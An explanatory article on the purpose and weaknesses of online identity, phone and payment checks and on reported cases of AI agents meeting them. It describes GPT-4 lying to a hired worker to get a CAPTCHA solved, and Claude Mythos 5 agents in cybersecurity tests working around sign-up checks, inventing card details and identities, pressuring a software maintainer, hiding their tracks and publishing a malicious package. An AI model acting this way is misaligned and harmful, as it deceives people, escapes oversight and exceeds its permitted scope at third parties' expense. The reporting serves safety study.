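# AI agents and the payment, phone and identity checks of online services

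## What payment, phone and identity checks are meant to establish

Most large online services check new users before giving them an account. The user enters a code from an email or text message, solves a picture puzzle, enters a card number or, at a bank or cryptocurrency exchange, photographs their passport and face. Engineers designed these checks for human applicants, including the few who wanted thousands of accounts. Software that fills in forms by itself now faces the same checks. This raises the practical question of whether a program with no phone number, and no money to buy one, can still open an account that requires one.

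An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that carries out a task over many steps. Each step, called an action, is a single use of a tool, such as loading a sign-up page, filling in a field or running a command. Most of a sign-up form requires nothing unusual of an agent, but the agent has difficulty when the form requires something outside its computer, such as a text message on a handset, a charge to a bank account or a face. How serious the obstacle is depends on what the service uses the check for.

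### Three purposes

A check can make each account take money or effort to open, tie the account to someone the service can hold responsible, or show that a person is present. Services often rely on a single phone check for all three purposes.

Cost matters because of the Sybil attack, in which one party presents itself as many. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, trace the idea to Douceur, who showed that a distributed system without a central authority cannot in general prevent it. The usual defence is to require a resource for each account, but this is weaker when one resource can serve several accounts. Suppose a phone number costs K and can verify up to m accounts, and each account has a further cost c that cannot be shared, such as the labour of filling in the form. If each account uses a separate number, g accounts cost g(K + c). If accounts share numbers,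 they cost K⌈g/m⌉ + gc, where ⌈g/m⌉ is g/m rounded up to a whole number. With the invented values K = $1, c = $0.10 and m = 5, a service that ignores sharing would estimate the cost at $1.10 per account, while an attacker who opens accounts in fives would pay only $0.30 each. Using published prices for phone verification, Maleki and colleagues estimate that ignoring sharing overstates the cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3.

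When g is 1, sharing saves nothing, because a single account costs K + c either way. A cost check can make ten thousand accounts expensive while leaving one account affordable to anyone who can buy a single phone number. It is therefore a weak obstacle to an agent that needs one account to finish one task, provided the agent can pay at all.

Services also use checks to establish who is responsible for an account, so that somebody bears the consequences of fraud or unpaid bills. The law requires banks, exchanges and some other firms to identify each customer through know-your-customer (KYC) checks. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the US federal standard on the subject, gives the starker example of an online system that can change how fast a dam releases water, where the dam's operator needs to know who made a change.

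A service that only wants to know that a person is present does not, in principle, need the person's name. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) argued for digital credentials that prove the holder is a person without revealing who. The later *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes a system in which an issuer examines a user's evidence and grants a credential, which the user then shows to services. A service that wants one account per person must also establish that its users are different people. According to *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020), many proposed tests of presence let one determined person complete the same tasks twice in succession for two identities.

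### What each check tests

Email confirmation is the least demanding of the common checks. The service sends a link or code, and the applicant uses it to show that they can read the inbox. The service infers that it can reach the user later, and perhaps that most people will not bother to set up dozens of addresses. A program can read an inbox as easily as a person can, so the check gives no evidence that a person is present. Some services also treat email as evidence of age. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of age verification on adult websites in Europe, found this option at 3 of 15 operators. The researchers could not complete the check at any of the three with personal email accounts, so it turned away ordinary users, whatever signal the operators were looking for.

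A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, often a set of images to sort, that its designers expect people to solve and programs to fail. It tests whether something on the user's side can produce the right answer at that moment. A right answer does not show that the user is a person if software has learned to solve the puzzle or has passed it to a paid human. Maleki and colleagues cite Motoyama and colleagues, who analysed CAPTCHA solving as a business.

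In a phone check, the service sends a one-time code to a phone number and asks the user to enter it. From a correct code, services infer that the user owns a handset and a SIM card, that the SIM cost money, and that a mobile operator may know the holder's name. They also assume that few people have many numbers. The code proves only that the user controlled the number at that moment. It doesn't show who owns the number, who else can read its messages, or whether the user will still have it tomorrow. Researchers noticed this gap long before AI agents. *Abusing Phone Numbers and Cross-Application Features for Crafting Targeted Attacks* (2015) reports that caller-identification apps verified the number at registration but nothing about the person or firm behind it.

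A phone number used for verification may not belong to a handset. Providers supply virtual numbers through the internet without tying them to a consumer's SIM card, and some websites show any visitor the messages that arrive on shared virtual numbers. *Your Code is 0000* (2023), a study of these disposable numbers, found one-time codes in nearly 80% of the messages it collected. The senders included banks, governments, Google and Facebook. Codes are also sold on a grey market, the verification-code market, where sellers receive sign-up codes on their own numbers and sell them, usually one at a time.

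Services differ in how much they rely on phone numbers. *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023) reports that Amazon required a unique number for each test account, Google let one number serve two accounts, and Facebook accepted an email address instead but blocked further accounts created in quick succession. Those rules may have changed since, but the strength of a phone check still depends on how many accounts the service allows per number.

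To check a payment card, the service asks the card's issuer to approve a charge, sometimes a tiny or temporary one. Approval shows that the account is active and has funds or credit. From this, the service infers that a bank has identified the cardholder and that the cardholder is the person typing. The first inference is fairly reliable for an ordinary credit card but much weaker for a prepaid one. The second is wrong whenever someone uses another person's card, with or without permission. Five of the 15 operators in *X-rated Compliance Theater* accepted credit cards as proof of age, and the study lists shared cards, temporary email addresses and virtual numbers as low-effort ways around the check. A stronger version asks the applicant to report the exact amount of a very small deposit, which only someone who can see the account can do.

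An identity-document check tests whether an image shows a genuine, unaltered document and whether its details match official or other reliable records. Under the standard by Temoshok and colleagues, automated inspection systems must accept no more than 10% of fraudulent documents and reject no more than 10% of genuine ones. Even a perfect inspection would establish only that the named person exists and that someone has a picture of their document.

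To check that the identity document belongs to the applicant, services compare its portrait with a live image of the applicant's face. They also run a liveness test, which checks that the face shown to the camera belongs to a person who is present. Temoshok and colleagues require that fewer than 7% of impostor attempts, such as a mask or a photograph held up to the lens, pass the liveness test, and that the face comparison wrongly match no more than one pair in 10,000. Both figures are based on the assumption that the live image comes from a real camera. In an injection attack, forged video enters the data stream after the camera, and they acknowledge that liveness tests and live document capture cannot deal with every such attack. A person who willingly takes the check on somebody else's behalf can also pass the liveness test, because that person is present.

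### What the US guidelines require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the fourth revision of its digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63, in July 2025, the first major revision since 2017. The guidelines set requirements for federal agencies, and other organisations, including commercial websites, may adopt them voluntarily. They are useful for judging a check because they specify how much weight each kind of evidence may be given.

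The rules for text-message codes depend on what the code is for. *Digital Identity Guidelines*, in its volume on authentication (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), covers users returning to an existing account. The only method it lists as "restricted" is a code sent over the public telephone network by text message or voice call. An organisation may still use this method if it assesses and accepts the risk, offers at least one unrestricted alternative, warns users and has a plan for when NIST withdraws its approval. It should also check for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change, before sending a code. The code must have at least six digits, work only once and expire after ten minutes. It does not count as resistant to phishing, because a user can type it into an impostor's page and the impostor can relay it to the real one. The guidelines forbid sending these codes by email, partly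 because a password alone may open the inbox.

NIST's volume on identity proofing treats a code sent at sign-up as a "confirmation code", which confirms only that the applicant has access to an address or number for future communication. The code can count towards identity only if the phone account is part of the evidence, meaning that the service has confirmed with the mobile operator or another reliable source that the account belongs to the person named. The usual phone check skips that step. The service sends a code to the number the applicant enters without checking whose it is, so in NIST's terms the sign-up involves no identity proofing.

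Above that baseline, the guidelines define three identity assurance levels (IALs) and grade evidence as fair, strong or superior. A bank or mobile-phone account can be fair evidence. Strong evidence must include a facial image or other biometric and come from an issuer under public or regulatory oversight. Superior evidence must also have a cryptographic signature, and its issuer must have enrolled the holder in an attended session.

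| Level | What the applicant supplies | Where it can happen | Attacks it is meant to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proofing | Nothing that links the account to a real person | Anywhere | None |
| IAL1 | One piece of evidence, fair or better, and personal details that the service checks against reliable records | Online without staff, by video or in person | Automated mass enrolment, invented identities |
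| IAL2 | One fair and one strong piece, two strong pieces, or one superior piece | Online without staff, by video or in person | Targeted attacks, stolen evidence, simple forgeries |
| IAL3 | Further evidence and at least one biometric, in a session with a trained member of staff | On site only | Advanced forgery, theft and deception |

A text-message code can confirm ownership of fair evidence at IAL2, but for strong evidence the code must be sent by post to an address that an authoritative source has validated. The delay is partly intentional, because it makes bulk attacks less profitable.

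IAL1 and IAL2 both permit a fully automated session, so a program could technically handle the applicant's side of the form. But the guidelines use "person" to mean only natural persons, and exclude organisations, things and other "non-person entities", so an agent has no assurance level of its own. An agent that gets through IAL1 has done so under somebody's name or an invented one.

### The chain of checks

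The rule that a bank account can serve as evidence rests on an earlier check: the bank had to identify its customer, so a later service can lean on the bank's work. Ordinary websites do something similar with less rigour. An email provider asks for a phone number, and other sites then treat the email address as a sign of a real user. This sequence, in which one account requires another, is a chain of checks. The software developer Simon Willison (Willison (2026)) quoted Anthropic's description of one that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 met on its way to an account at PyPI, the public registry of Python software. With the bank's own check added at the end, it runs like this:

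> registry account → needs an email address → needs a phone number → needs money → needs a bank account or card → needs an identified person

Each arrow in this chain is the policy of particular providers, and an applicant can choose among providers, so the chain does not guarantee that every registry account leads back to somebody. If one acceptable email service asks for no phone number, everything to the right of that arrow drops out. The same happens if a number is free, or if the money comes from a source that never identified anyone. An applicant can also start partway along the chain with an account that someone else has already verified. *Your Code is 0000* found that some operators of disposable numbers seemed to have strong ties to underground markets in such accounts. The chain is therefore only as strict as the easiest route through it, and a service that relies on it has to look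 into the policies of providers it does not control.

Information about the user is also lost along the chain. The bank has a name, but the mobile operator may have only a record that someone paid. The email provider has a record that someone once responded from a phone number, and the registry has a record that an inbox exists. Unless each provider passes the name on, the chain is much better at making accounts cost money than at showing who is responsible for them.

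The chain of checks blocks a program that has no phone number or money only as long as every available route requires one or the other and nobody supplies what is missing.

### What an agent lacks and what its operator can lend

By default, an agent has none of the things required at the right-hand end of the chain. It has no legal personality, so it cannot make a contract or hold a bank account in its own name. It also has no SIM card, passport or face, and there is no obvious substitute. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on agents and blockchains, explains that schemes for proving personhood do not work for agents because they rely on a human body or social ties to establish uniqueness, whereas an operator can copy an agent at almost no cost and present the copies as independent parties. The paper suggests fingerprints of the underlying model, statements from the operator and financial deposits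 as possible replacements, but finds that no current standard can guarantee that two agents are distinct.

The operator, meaning the person or firm that runs the agent, can supply most of what these checks require and the agent lacks. An operator who wants an agent to book a hotel may give it a card number, leave a browser logged in to an email account, and pass on any code sent to the operator's phone. The operator has to take a face check in person, but it lasts about a minute and the agent can do the rest.

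The checks establish more or less depending on which card and phone number the operator lends the agent. If both are in the operator's own name, the checks still show that someone has paid and someone is answerable, and the service is wrong only in assuming that a person is at the keyboard. If the operator lends a prepaid card and a virtual number, the checks may show only that someone spent money. The service often cannot tell these cases apart, since a correct code looks the same whoever enters it. NIST accepts a similar limit for human users. Its protections address the theft of credentials, and it notes that few technical controls can detect or prevent a user sharing them on purpose.

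## What agents have done when they met these checks

In published tests of agents at sign-up pages, the testers acted as the operator. Some gave the agent a bank card or a ready-made account before it started, and others gave it nothing, so a success or failure can mean quite different things in different tests.

### The 2023 baseline

The best-known episode comes from OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for its language model GPT-4. According to OpenAI, the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA and messaged a worker on a website for hiring help with small jobs. The worker asked, apparently joking, whether they were dealing with a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should hide what it was and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. Cox reports in Vice that, in OpenAI's description, the worker then provided the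 answer, and that researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, ran the test.

*How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critical essay based on ARC's six-page log of the test, adds facts that most retellings omit. ARC gave the model the details of a debit card with a balance of $250. The first task was only to have a person open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service and send back the login details. The worker did this without asking about robots. When the model tried to check the login details, it met two more CAPTCHAs. According to the essay, a member of ARC's staff then overrode the model's reasoning and pushed it to go back to the worker, who asked about robots in that later exchange. The page had timed out by the time the worker had sent the last answer and the model had decided to pay, so the model never logged in.

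The essay is openly hostile to ARC and gives one person's reading of the log. But its claims that the operators supplied a payment card and steered the model fit the practice that ARC's evaluation team described in its next publication. If the essay is right, the episode is good evidence that a 2023 model would deceive someone to get past a check once its operators had pushed it to that point, but poor evidence that it could have reached the check without their money.

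That team became METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI models can do. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) reports METR's wider test of whether agents could gather resources and copy themselves without help. The researchers built four agents from two versions of GPT-4 and one of Anthropic's Claude. Software around each model ran its commands on a virtual machine, and three of the agents could also browse the web. Each agent attempted 12 tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part.

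Kinniment and colleagues noted that their agents often failed to create accounts with web services such as email providers. If every task had begun with a sign-up, this weakness would have determined most of the results, so the researchers supplied the accounts for most tasks. They provided an email account and a debit card for the phishing task, and an account with a telephony provider for a task to make a phone call. Two of the four agents placed the call. These results mostly measure what the agents could do after a person had passed the checks for them.

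Human overseers also reviewed actions that would affect the outside world and sometimes simulated the result instead of carrying them out. When a model refused a task as unethical, they rewrote the refusal as a statement that it would make a plan, and let it continue. They did this ten times in one phishing run, for about 6% of the agent's actions. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to measure whether the agents could do the tasks, not whether they were inclined to.

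The agents met a real check in only a few cases. In the phishing run, the agent needed a web host for a fake login page. It ignored the email address it had been lent and typed an invented one. It filled in the first host's form but was deterred by a security check, and at the second host it kept clicking on the wrong part of the page. In another case, an overseer ended a browsing session after it reached a CAPTCHA. The agent tried other approaches but did not complete its task.

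The Bitcoin task is more informative because it involved no check. The agents had to set up a wallet that could send and receive payments. Anyone can create a self-held wallet, a cryptocurrency account controlled by whoever holds its secret key, without applying to a company or proving their identity. None of the four agents completed the task. One created a wallet but then got stuck in a loop trying to access its credentials, and the other three could not get their commands or programs to work. Because these agents failed even without a check, we can learn little from them about how strong the checks are. Kinniment and colleagues warned that better software or further training might produce much more capable agents from the same models.

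### The Mythos 5 run

One of the 2023 agents got stuck in a repetitive loop on more than half of the tasks it didn't complete. Three years later, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 kept going for 1,881 actions and changed its approach several times when a check stopped it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) gave the first account of the run.

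The agent was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The agent found a document with instructions for the company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on the PyPI registry and wait for the company's systems to install it. To publish the package it needed a registry account, so it met the series of checks described earlier, which required an email address, then a phone number, then money.

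Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September 2026 with a timeline of the run by action number. The timeline labels only some stages. The shares below come from dividing its approximate figures.

| Actions (approximate) | What the agent was doing | Number of actions | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–85 | Reaching the internet and choosing its plan | 85 | 5% |
| 85–300 | Trying email providers | 215 | 11% |
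| 300–560 | Looking for a phone number and for money | 260 | 14% |
| 560–1,395 | No label | 835 | 44% |
| 1,395–1,450 | Publishing the package, which real machines installed | 55 | 3% |
| 1,456–1,560 | Collecting credentials and using them on a real company | 104 | 6% |
| 1,685–1,881 | Trying a second malicious package | 196 | 10% |
| Remaining gaps | No label | 131 | 7% |

The agent first looked for a free phone number but found none that worked, so it tried to get money to pay for one. It tried credentials for online payment processors, searched for cryptocurrency and, on a real checkout page for a one-dollar charge, entered a card number that developers use for test payments. It obtained no funds. It then went back a step, found a free email provider whose domain PyPI had not blocked, and used that address to register by a route that did not include a phone check.

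Anthropic does not say what the agent did in the 835 actions between about 560 and 1,395. The agent must have found a working email provider during this stretch, because it did so after the search for money had failed and before it published anything. Anthropic says the agent spent most of the session trying to upload the package, including its attempts to register email accounts and find phone numbers. The stages labelled as email, phone number, money and publication total 530 actions, or 28% of the run. If "most" means more than half of all actions, at least 400 or so of the unlabelled actions went on the same effort. The search for an account therefore probably took much more than the quarter of the run that the labels suggest. Anthropic has released the transcript, so an exact count is possible.

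The phone check stopped the agent wherever the agent met it. The agent took hundreds of actions trying to get past it, but failed because it had no money. A human spammer might have given up after so many failures or moved on to another registry, but the agent had many hours of computing time and no other work to do. The failures would not have been obvious to anyone watching from outside, because they were spread over many providers and each could see only its own share.

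The weak point was PyPI's dependence on email providers, which it acknowledged in *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025). PyPI explained that accepting any valid email address hands some of the responsibility for account security to the email provider. It refused some registrations using a list of disposable email domains, and added another domain after a spam campaign had created more than 250 accounts and published more than 1,500 projects. Such a list blocks only domains that someone has already reported, and an agent that tries one provider after another is well suited to finding unreported ones.

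In this run, the sign-up checks delayed the attack, but PyPI's later defences were more effective. Its security systems automatically removed the package less than an hour after publication, according to Anthropic's corrected figure. This limited the attack's spread, though 15 outside systems had already installed the package. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors that deliberately install new packages to inspect them. One vendor's scanner leaked its access credentials in the process, and the agent used them to enter that company's live database.

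In the other three incidents that Anthropic has disclosed, Claude models did not need to open an account in their own name. They got into real organisations' systems by means such as weak passwords and exposed credentials. A service with strict sign-up checks can still be open to this kind of access.

### Whether the model knew the checks were real

The evidence so far concerns what the agent was able to do. Whether an agent will keep trying to get past a check is a separate question, and for Mythos 5 it depends partly on what the model takes the check to be.

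In July, Anthropic wrote that the model believed the registry was part of the simulation, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (a fault in the model's own conduct). In September, it withdrew the claim about the model's belief. The company now thinks it should not have made such strong statements about what the model believed based only on the model's own words. It attributes the conduct to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task.

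Anthropic's main evidence for this view is a comparison with fresh copies of Mythos 5. Researchers showed the copies each tool output from the run, one at a time and without the surrounding transcript, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be likely signs of a real system. In the run itself, the model clearly described incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The model could recognise real services, but something in the accumulated context led it to read them as fake.

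At action 81 the model noticed bot protection on PyPI's registration page and wrote that it "smells like the REAL internet". At the next action it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, but then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. Later it supposed that the simulation might include text-message services, and that a simulated payment processor might have a button for pretending to pay. The model treated each check as another part of the exercise to solve, whereas a person usually takes bot protection as a sign that someone is guarding the site.

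As the model put more work into getting the account, it also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic's researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked it about this. Shortly after the model had committed to the plan, it acknowledged the possibility in up to about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and stayed between roughly 5% and 25% while the model looked for a phone number and money. By the time it published the package, it almost never acknowledged any real effect.

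Anthropic also looked for signs of doubt in the model's internal activity, using a tool that turns that activity into text. The model called the one-dollar checkout simulated, but the tool's output described a real payment page. Such tools can produce false details, and Anthropic treats these results as only weakly suggestive.

### What made the model stop

To find out what would have changed the agent's conduct, the researchers used resampling: they edited the transcript just before the model committed to uploading the package, then reran the model from that point. The edits added signs that the network was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the rate at which it acted outside the exercise barely changed.

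When a blunter line of output stated that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model stopped trying to upload the package by its original route in every rerun, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. An instruction limiting the agent to the systems named in its task made it stop 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next step, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model continues a course of action largely because it is already following it.

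In a different incident, Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the attack was authorised. In reruns of that transcript, it acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. The figure was about 67% when an old domain registration record was added to make the site look more real. It fell to about 23% when the site's output included a banner stating that access was not permitted, and most of the remaining actions only read pages without changing anything. These results come from one model and one edited transcript, and a banner does not stop an agent whose operator tells it to continue. Still, people who run websites can easily add a plain statement of who may use them, and such a statement influenced this model more than evidence that the site was real.

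Anthropic reports that researchers paused the Mythos 5 run at action 81 and asked the model how likely it was that the target was real infrastructure belonging to someone else. It answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead at all, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. It also said that registering a throwaway account was not itself the harmful step, and that it would abort if it met identity verification that looked genuine.

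The model's answer is weak evidence that document and face checks deter agents even when phone checks do not. Anthropic's account mentions no document or face check in the run, so nobody saw what the agent would have done at one. The promise also relies on the model to judge what looks genuine, and it had just explained away real bot protection. In the same answer, the model said that its package would only gather information, but in the actual run the package collected credentials, and the agent used them to enter a company's database.

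Another model in Anthropic's investigation gave similar assurances but usually did not act on them, so asking a model what it would do at a check is a poor substitute for observing it there. The researchers asked an internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real. It said it would not in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those 225 cases it then carried on with its task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

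### Other models and repeated trials

All of this comes from a single run of Mythos 5. To see how typical it was, Anthropic built simulated versions of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. It then counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into someone else's system. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%.

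These figures count several kinds of behaviour, of which faking an identity was only one, so they don't measure how often models got past sign-up checks. They also probably overstate what would happen in ordinary circumstances, because Anthropic's automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In every run with a severe action, the model had said that the situation was fake in some way, and in this test the internet was in fact simulated. The figures are more useful for comparing models. Mythos 5 stands out, but newer models did not consistently do better than older ones. The older Claude Opus 4.6 was at 21%, below both of the newest models, and Claude Sonnet 5 was lowest at 12%.

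Anthropic also placed other models at the point in the original transcript where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, and looked only at their next step. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined to proceed every time, Mythos 5.1 declined in about 85% of cases, and Mythos 5 itself declined in about 23%. The test is limited because it covers only one step, taken after another model's work, but it suggests that an agent's persistence at a registry's sign-up page depends heavily on which model it runs on. The registry can't easily tell which model that is.

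Mythos 5 had shown some of the same conduct while Anthropic was training it. When the intended solution to certain tasks on mock websites was unavailable, the model sometimes guessed card numbers and security codes or submitted invented personal or financial details on application forms. In one task it had access to a colleague's credit card and noted that using it without clear permission might be financial misuse, but it went ahead because, in its words, it was in a sandbox anyway. Anthropic found that the model excused reckless or dishonest acts in this way in about 0.025% of its training episodes.

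A payment check would normally reject the invented card numbers but might well accept the colleague's card. The model had correctly concluded that the websites in training were fake. Anthropic is concerned that so much practice on simulated sites may lead a model to assume a site is simulated whenever it is unsure. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of the tasks.

### Invented identities at a code-hosting site

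Like Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw this model act under a false identity. This happened in AISI's own cybersecurity exercises between 25 and 28 July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models, 43 of them with Mythos 5. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

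In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered taking on a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

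AISI does not say in its summary which sign-up checks the agent met when it created these identities, or whether any of them required a phone number. A reader's comment under Schneier (2026), *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, lists events from AISI's longer technical report, including fake accounts and an email set-up that needed no account. If that list is accurate, the agent had again found a way to use email with very little checking. However, the comment is second-hand evidence and does not show whether the agent passed a demanding check or never faced one.

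GitHub restricted some network traffic, and the agent used an anonymity network to get round this. AISI's security team noticed data leaving through that network and began to investigate. The restriction did not keep the agent out, but it led the agent to behave more conspicuously. A check may be worth having for this reason alone, provided that somebody is watching for such behaviour.

In a finding with no parallel in the Anthropic run, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had already opened. Later agents found and used the instructions. The calculation by Maleki and colleagues concerned one phone number shared among several accounts, whereas here several agents shared the accounts themselves. Each agent after the first could skip the sign-up, however strict it was.

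Anthropic told its agents in the prompt that they had no internet access, whereas AISI deliberately allowed access so that its agents could download tools. AISI did not tell them to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models trained to behave well. Schneier, who read the published prompt, thinks that the models found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. AISI says that the prompt was misconfigured in some runs, which made the task seem impossible within its limits. This cannot fully explain the agents' behaviour, because they behaved the same way in other runs with correct instructions. AISI is unsure when, or to what extent, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

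### The conditions behind these results

Both incidents happened under conditions that ordinary users do not get. Anthropic and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, to measure the models' full capabilities, and the agents' tasks were attacks from the start. Anthropic tested its released classifiers on the transcripts of the three incidents it had disclosed in July, and reports that they would have blocked all three. This is reassuring about malicious packages but much less so about sign-ups, because the classifiers look for signs of an attack. An agent that opens an email account for a harmless errand would be unlikely to trigger them.

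These cases don't show how often agents try to get past a check. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic was looking for serious harm, so the results would not have included an agent that met a phone check and gave up, or quietly found another provider.

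So far, most of the evidence comes from the organisations whose models or tests were involved. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the incident periods and to employees, whom Anthropic will allow to share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended. AISI also intends to have METR review its incident, but was still settling the scope when it published its report.

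## Estimating what a phone check costs to pass

The agent running on Mythos 5 failed phone checks because it had no way to pay for a number, so it would have failed at almost any price. How well a check keeps out those who can pay depends on the price of a code, which is usually very low. In the year to July 2025, sellers charged an average of 26 cents for a sign-up code sent to a US number.

### How sellers keep codes cheap

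Sellers in the verification-code market hold large stocks of phone numbers. Some are virtual, and others belong to physical cards in SIM farms, where one operator runs many cards at once. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, which summarises a study from December 2025, describes small sellers that trade in existing accounts or build up new ones by hand, while the largest take bulk orders and have customer support.

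A seller can use the same number many times because each platform sees only its own sign-ups. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge study, says that one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Sellers recover the cost of the card by selling codes for popular apps such as Facebook and Telegram. At the study's worldwide averages, one WhatsApp code and one Telegram code together bring in $1.91. Sellers can then profit from codes for the many smaller platforms, even at a few cents each.

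Maleki and colleagues modelled a different kind of sharing, in which several accounts at one service use the same number. The service can limit that kind because it can count its own accounts. But it cannot see how many other platforms have sent codes to the number, so even a rule of one account per number leaves the price of a code far below the price of a SIM card.

A police operation in October 2025 gives some idea of how heavily sellers reuse their SIM cards. TechRadar's *Massive SIM farm network powering 49 million fake accounts taken apart* reports that police from four countries, working with Europol, the EU's police agency, seized 40,000 cards and about 1,200 devices that each run many cards. Europol believes the network's customers had created more than 49 million accounts, or over 1,200 for each of the 40,000 cards. The true number per card must be lower, because the police also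 seized hundreds of thousands of other cards and the network had probably discarded many more. But even with ten times as many cards, each would have served about 120 accounts.

In 2014, Thomas and colleagues published a study of Google accounts that had passed a phone check, and Maleki and colleagues use its prices in their model. A code cost 14 cents, a SIM card bought in bulk cost 14 to 42 cents, and a finished account cost as little as 8.5 cents. To sell an account for less than the price of a code, sellers had to spread the cost of a number over several accounts or find a cheaper kind of number, and they seem to have done both. Of the abusive accounts, 58% were in groups of five or more accounts that shared a number, and prices across the market dropped by 30–40% while sellers were relying heavily on free internet phone numbers. Prices recovered after Google penalised sign-ups from the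 internet phone providers that sellers abused most often. Maleki and colleagues caution that this sequence does not prove what caused the price changes, but we would expect it if refusing virtual numbers makes accounts more expensive.

Receiving a code through one of the shared numbers on public websites costs nothing. *Your Code is 0000* found that people used these numbers mostly to get past phone checks. Messages related to creating fake accounts had grown from thousands a year in a 2018 measurement to millions, and the study found no effective protection against this use at the services it examined. However, a free number is unreliable for any particular sign-up because hundreds of strangers may already have tried it there.

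### What the Cambridge index measures

*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) gave the first systematic measurement of the market. Its Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index records the daily price of a code for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, including social networks, online banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and cloud providers. The averages below cover 25 July 2024 to 27 July 2025.

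| Country of the number | Average price per code | Platform | Average price per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| | | Meta, Grindr, Shopify | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. They explain the differences between platforms by what other users can see. WhatsApp and Telegram tie an account to a visible phone number, so someone who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. On Facebook, an account opened with a Russian number can post about US elections without most readers noticing its origin.

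Prices before elections fit this explanation. The team looked at eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections and found that the price of codes in the countries about to vote rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. They found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. They suspect that influence campaigns caused the rises, although prices alone don't show who bought the codes.

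If a service accepts phone numbers from any country, passing its check costs only as much as a number from the cheapest country. A Japanese shop that also accepts British numbers has a check that costs about 10 cents to pass, even if a Japanese number costs more. The shop could raise that cost by accepting only Japanese numbers, but it would then turn away every customer with a foreign phone.

The index's prices are approximate, even though they are given in cents. According to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*, the team identified 17 sellers, ranked them by web traffic and examined the top ten. They chose five that published prices and stock openly and whose codes seemed comparable in quality. According to the university's account, the index uses four at a time and keeps others in reserve. A script collects the advertised prices and weights each by the number of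 codes on offer. If one seller lists 9,000 codes at 8 cents and another lists 1,000 at 50 cents, the weighted average is about 12 cents, even if only the 50-cent codes usually work.

The methodology page also gives a "typical" price of about 50 cents, well above most of the platform averages, with no explanation of how the team arrived at it. A service can estimate what its own check costs to pass by looking up its platform in the index, which updates daily, and using the published averages only as a rough guide.

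### Why some codes fail

The researchers also bought codes and tested them. When they tried to verify US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large supplier and over 90% with another. The university's account omits the number of attempts, so the exact percentages may be unreliable, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance unless the trial was very small.

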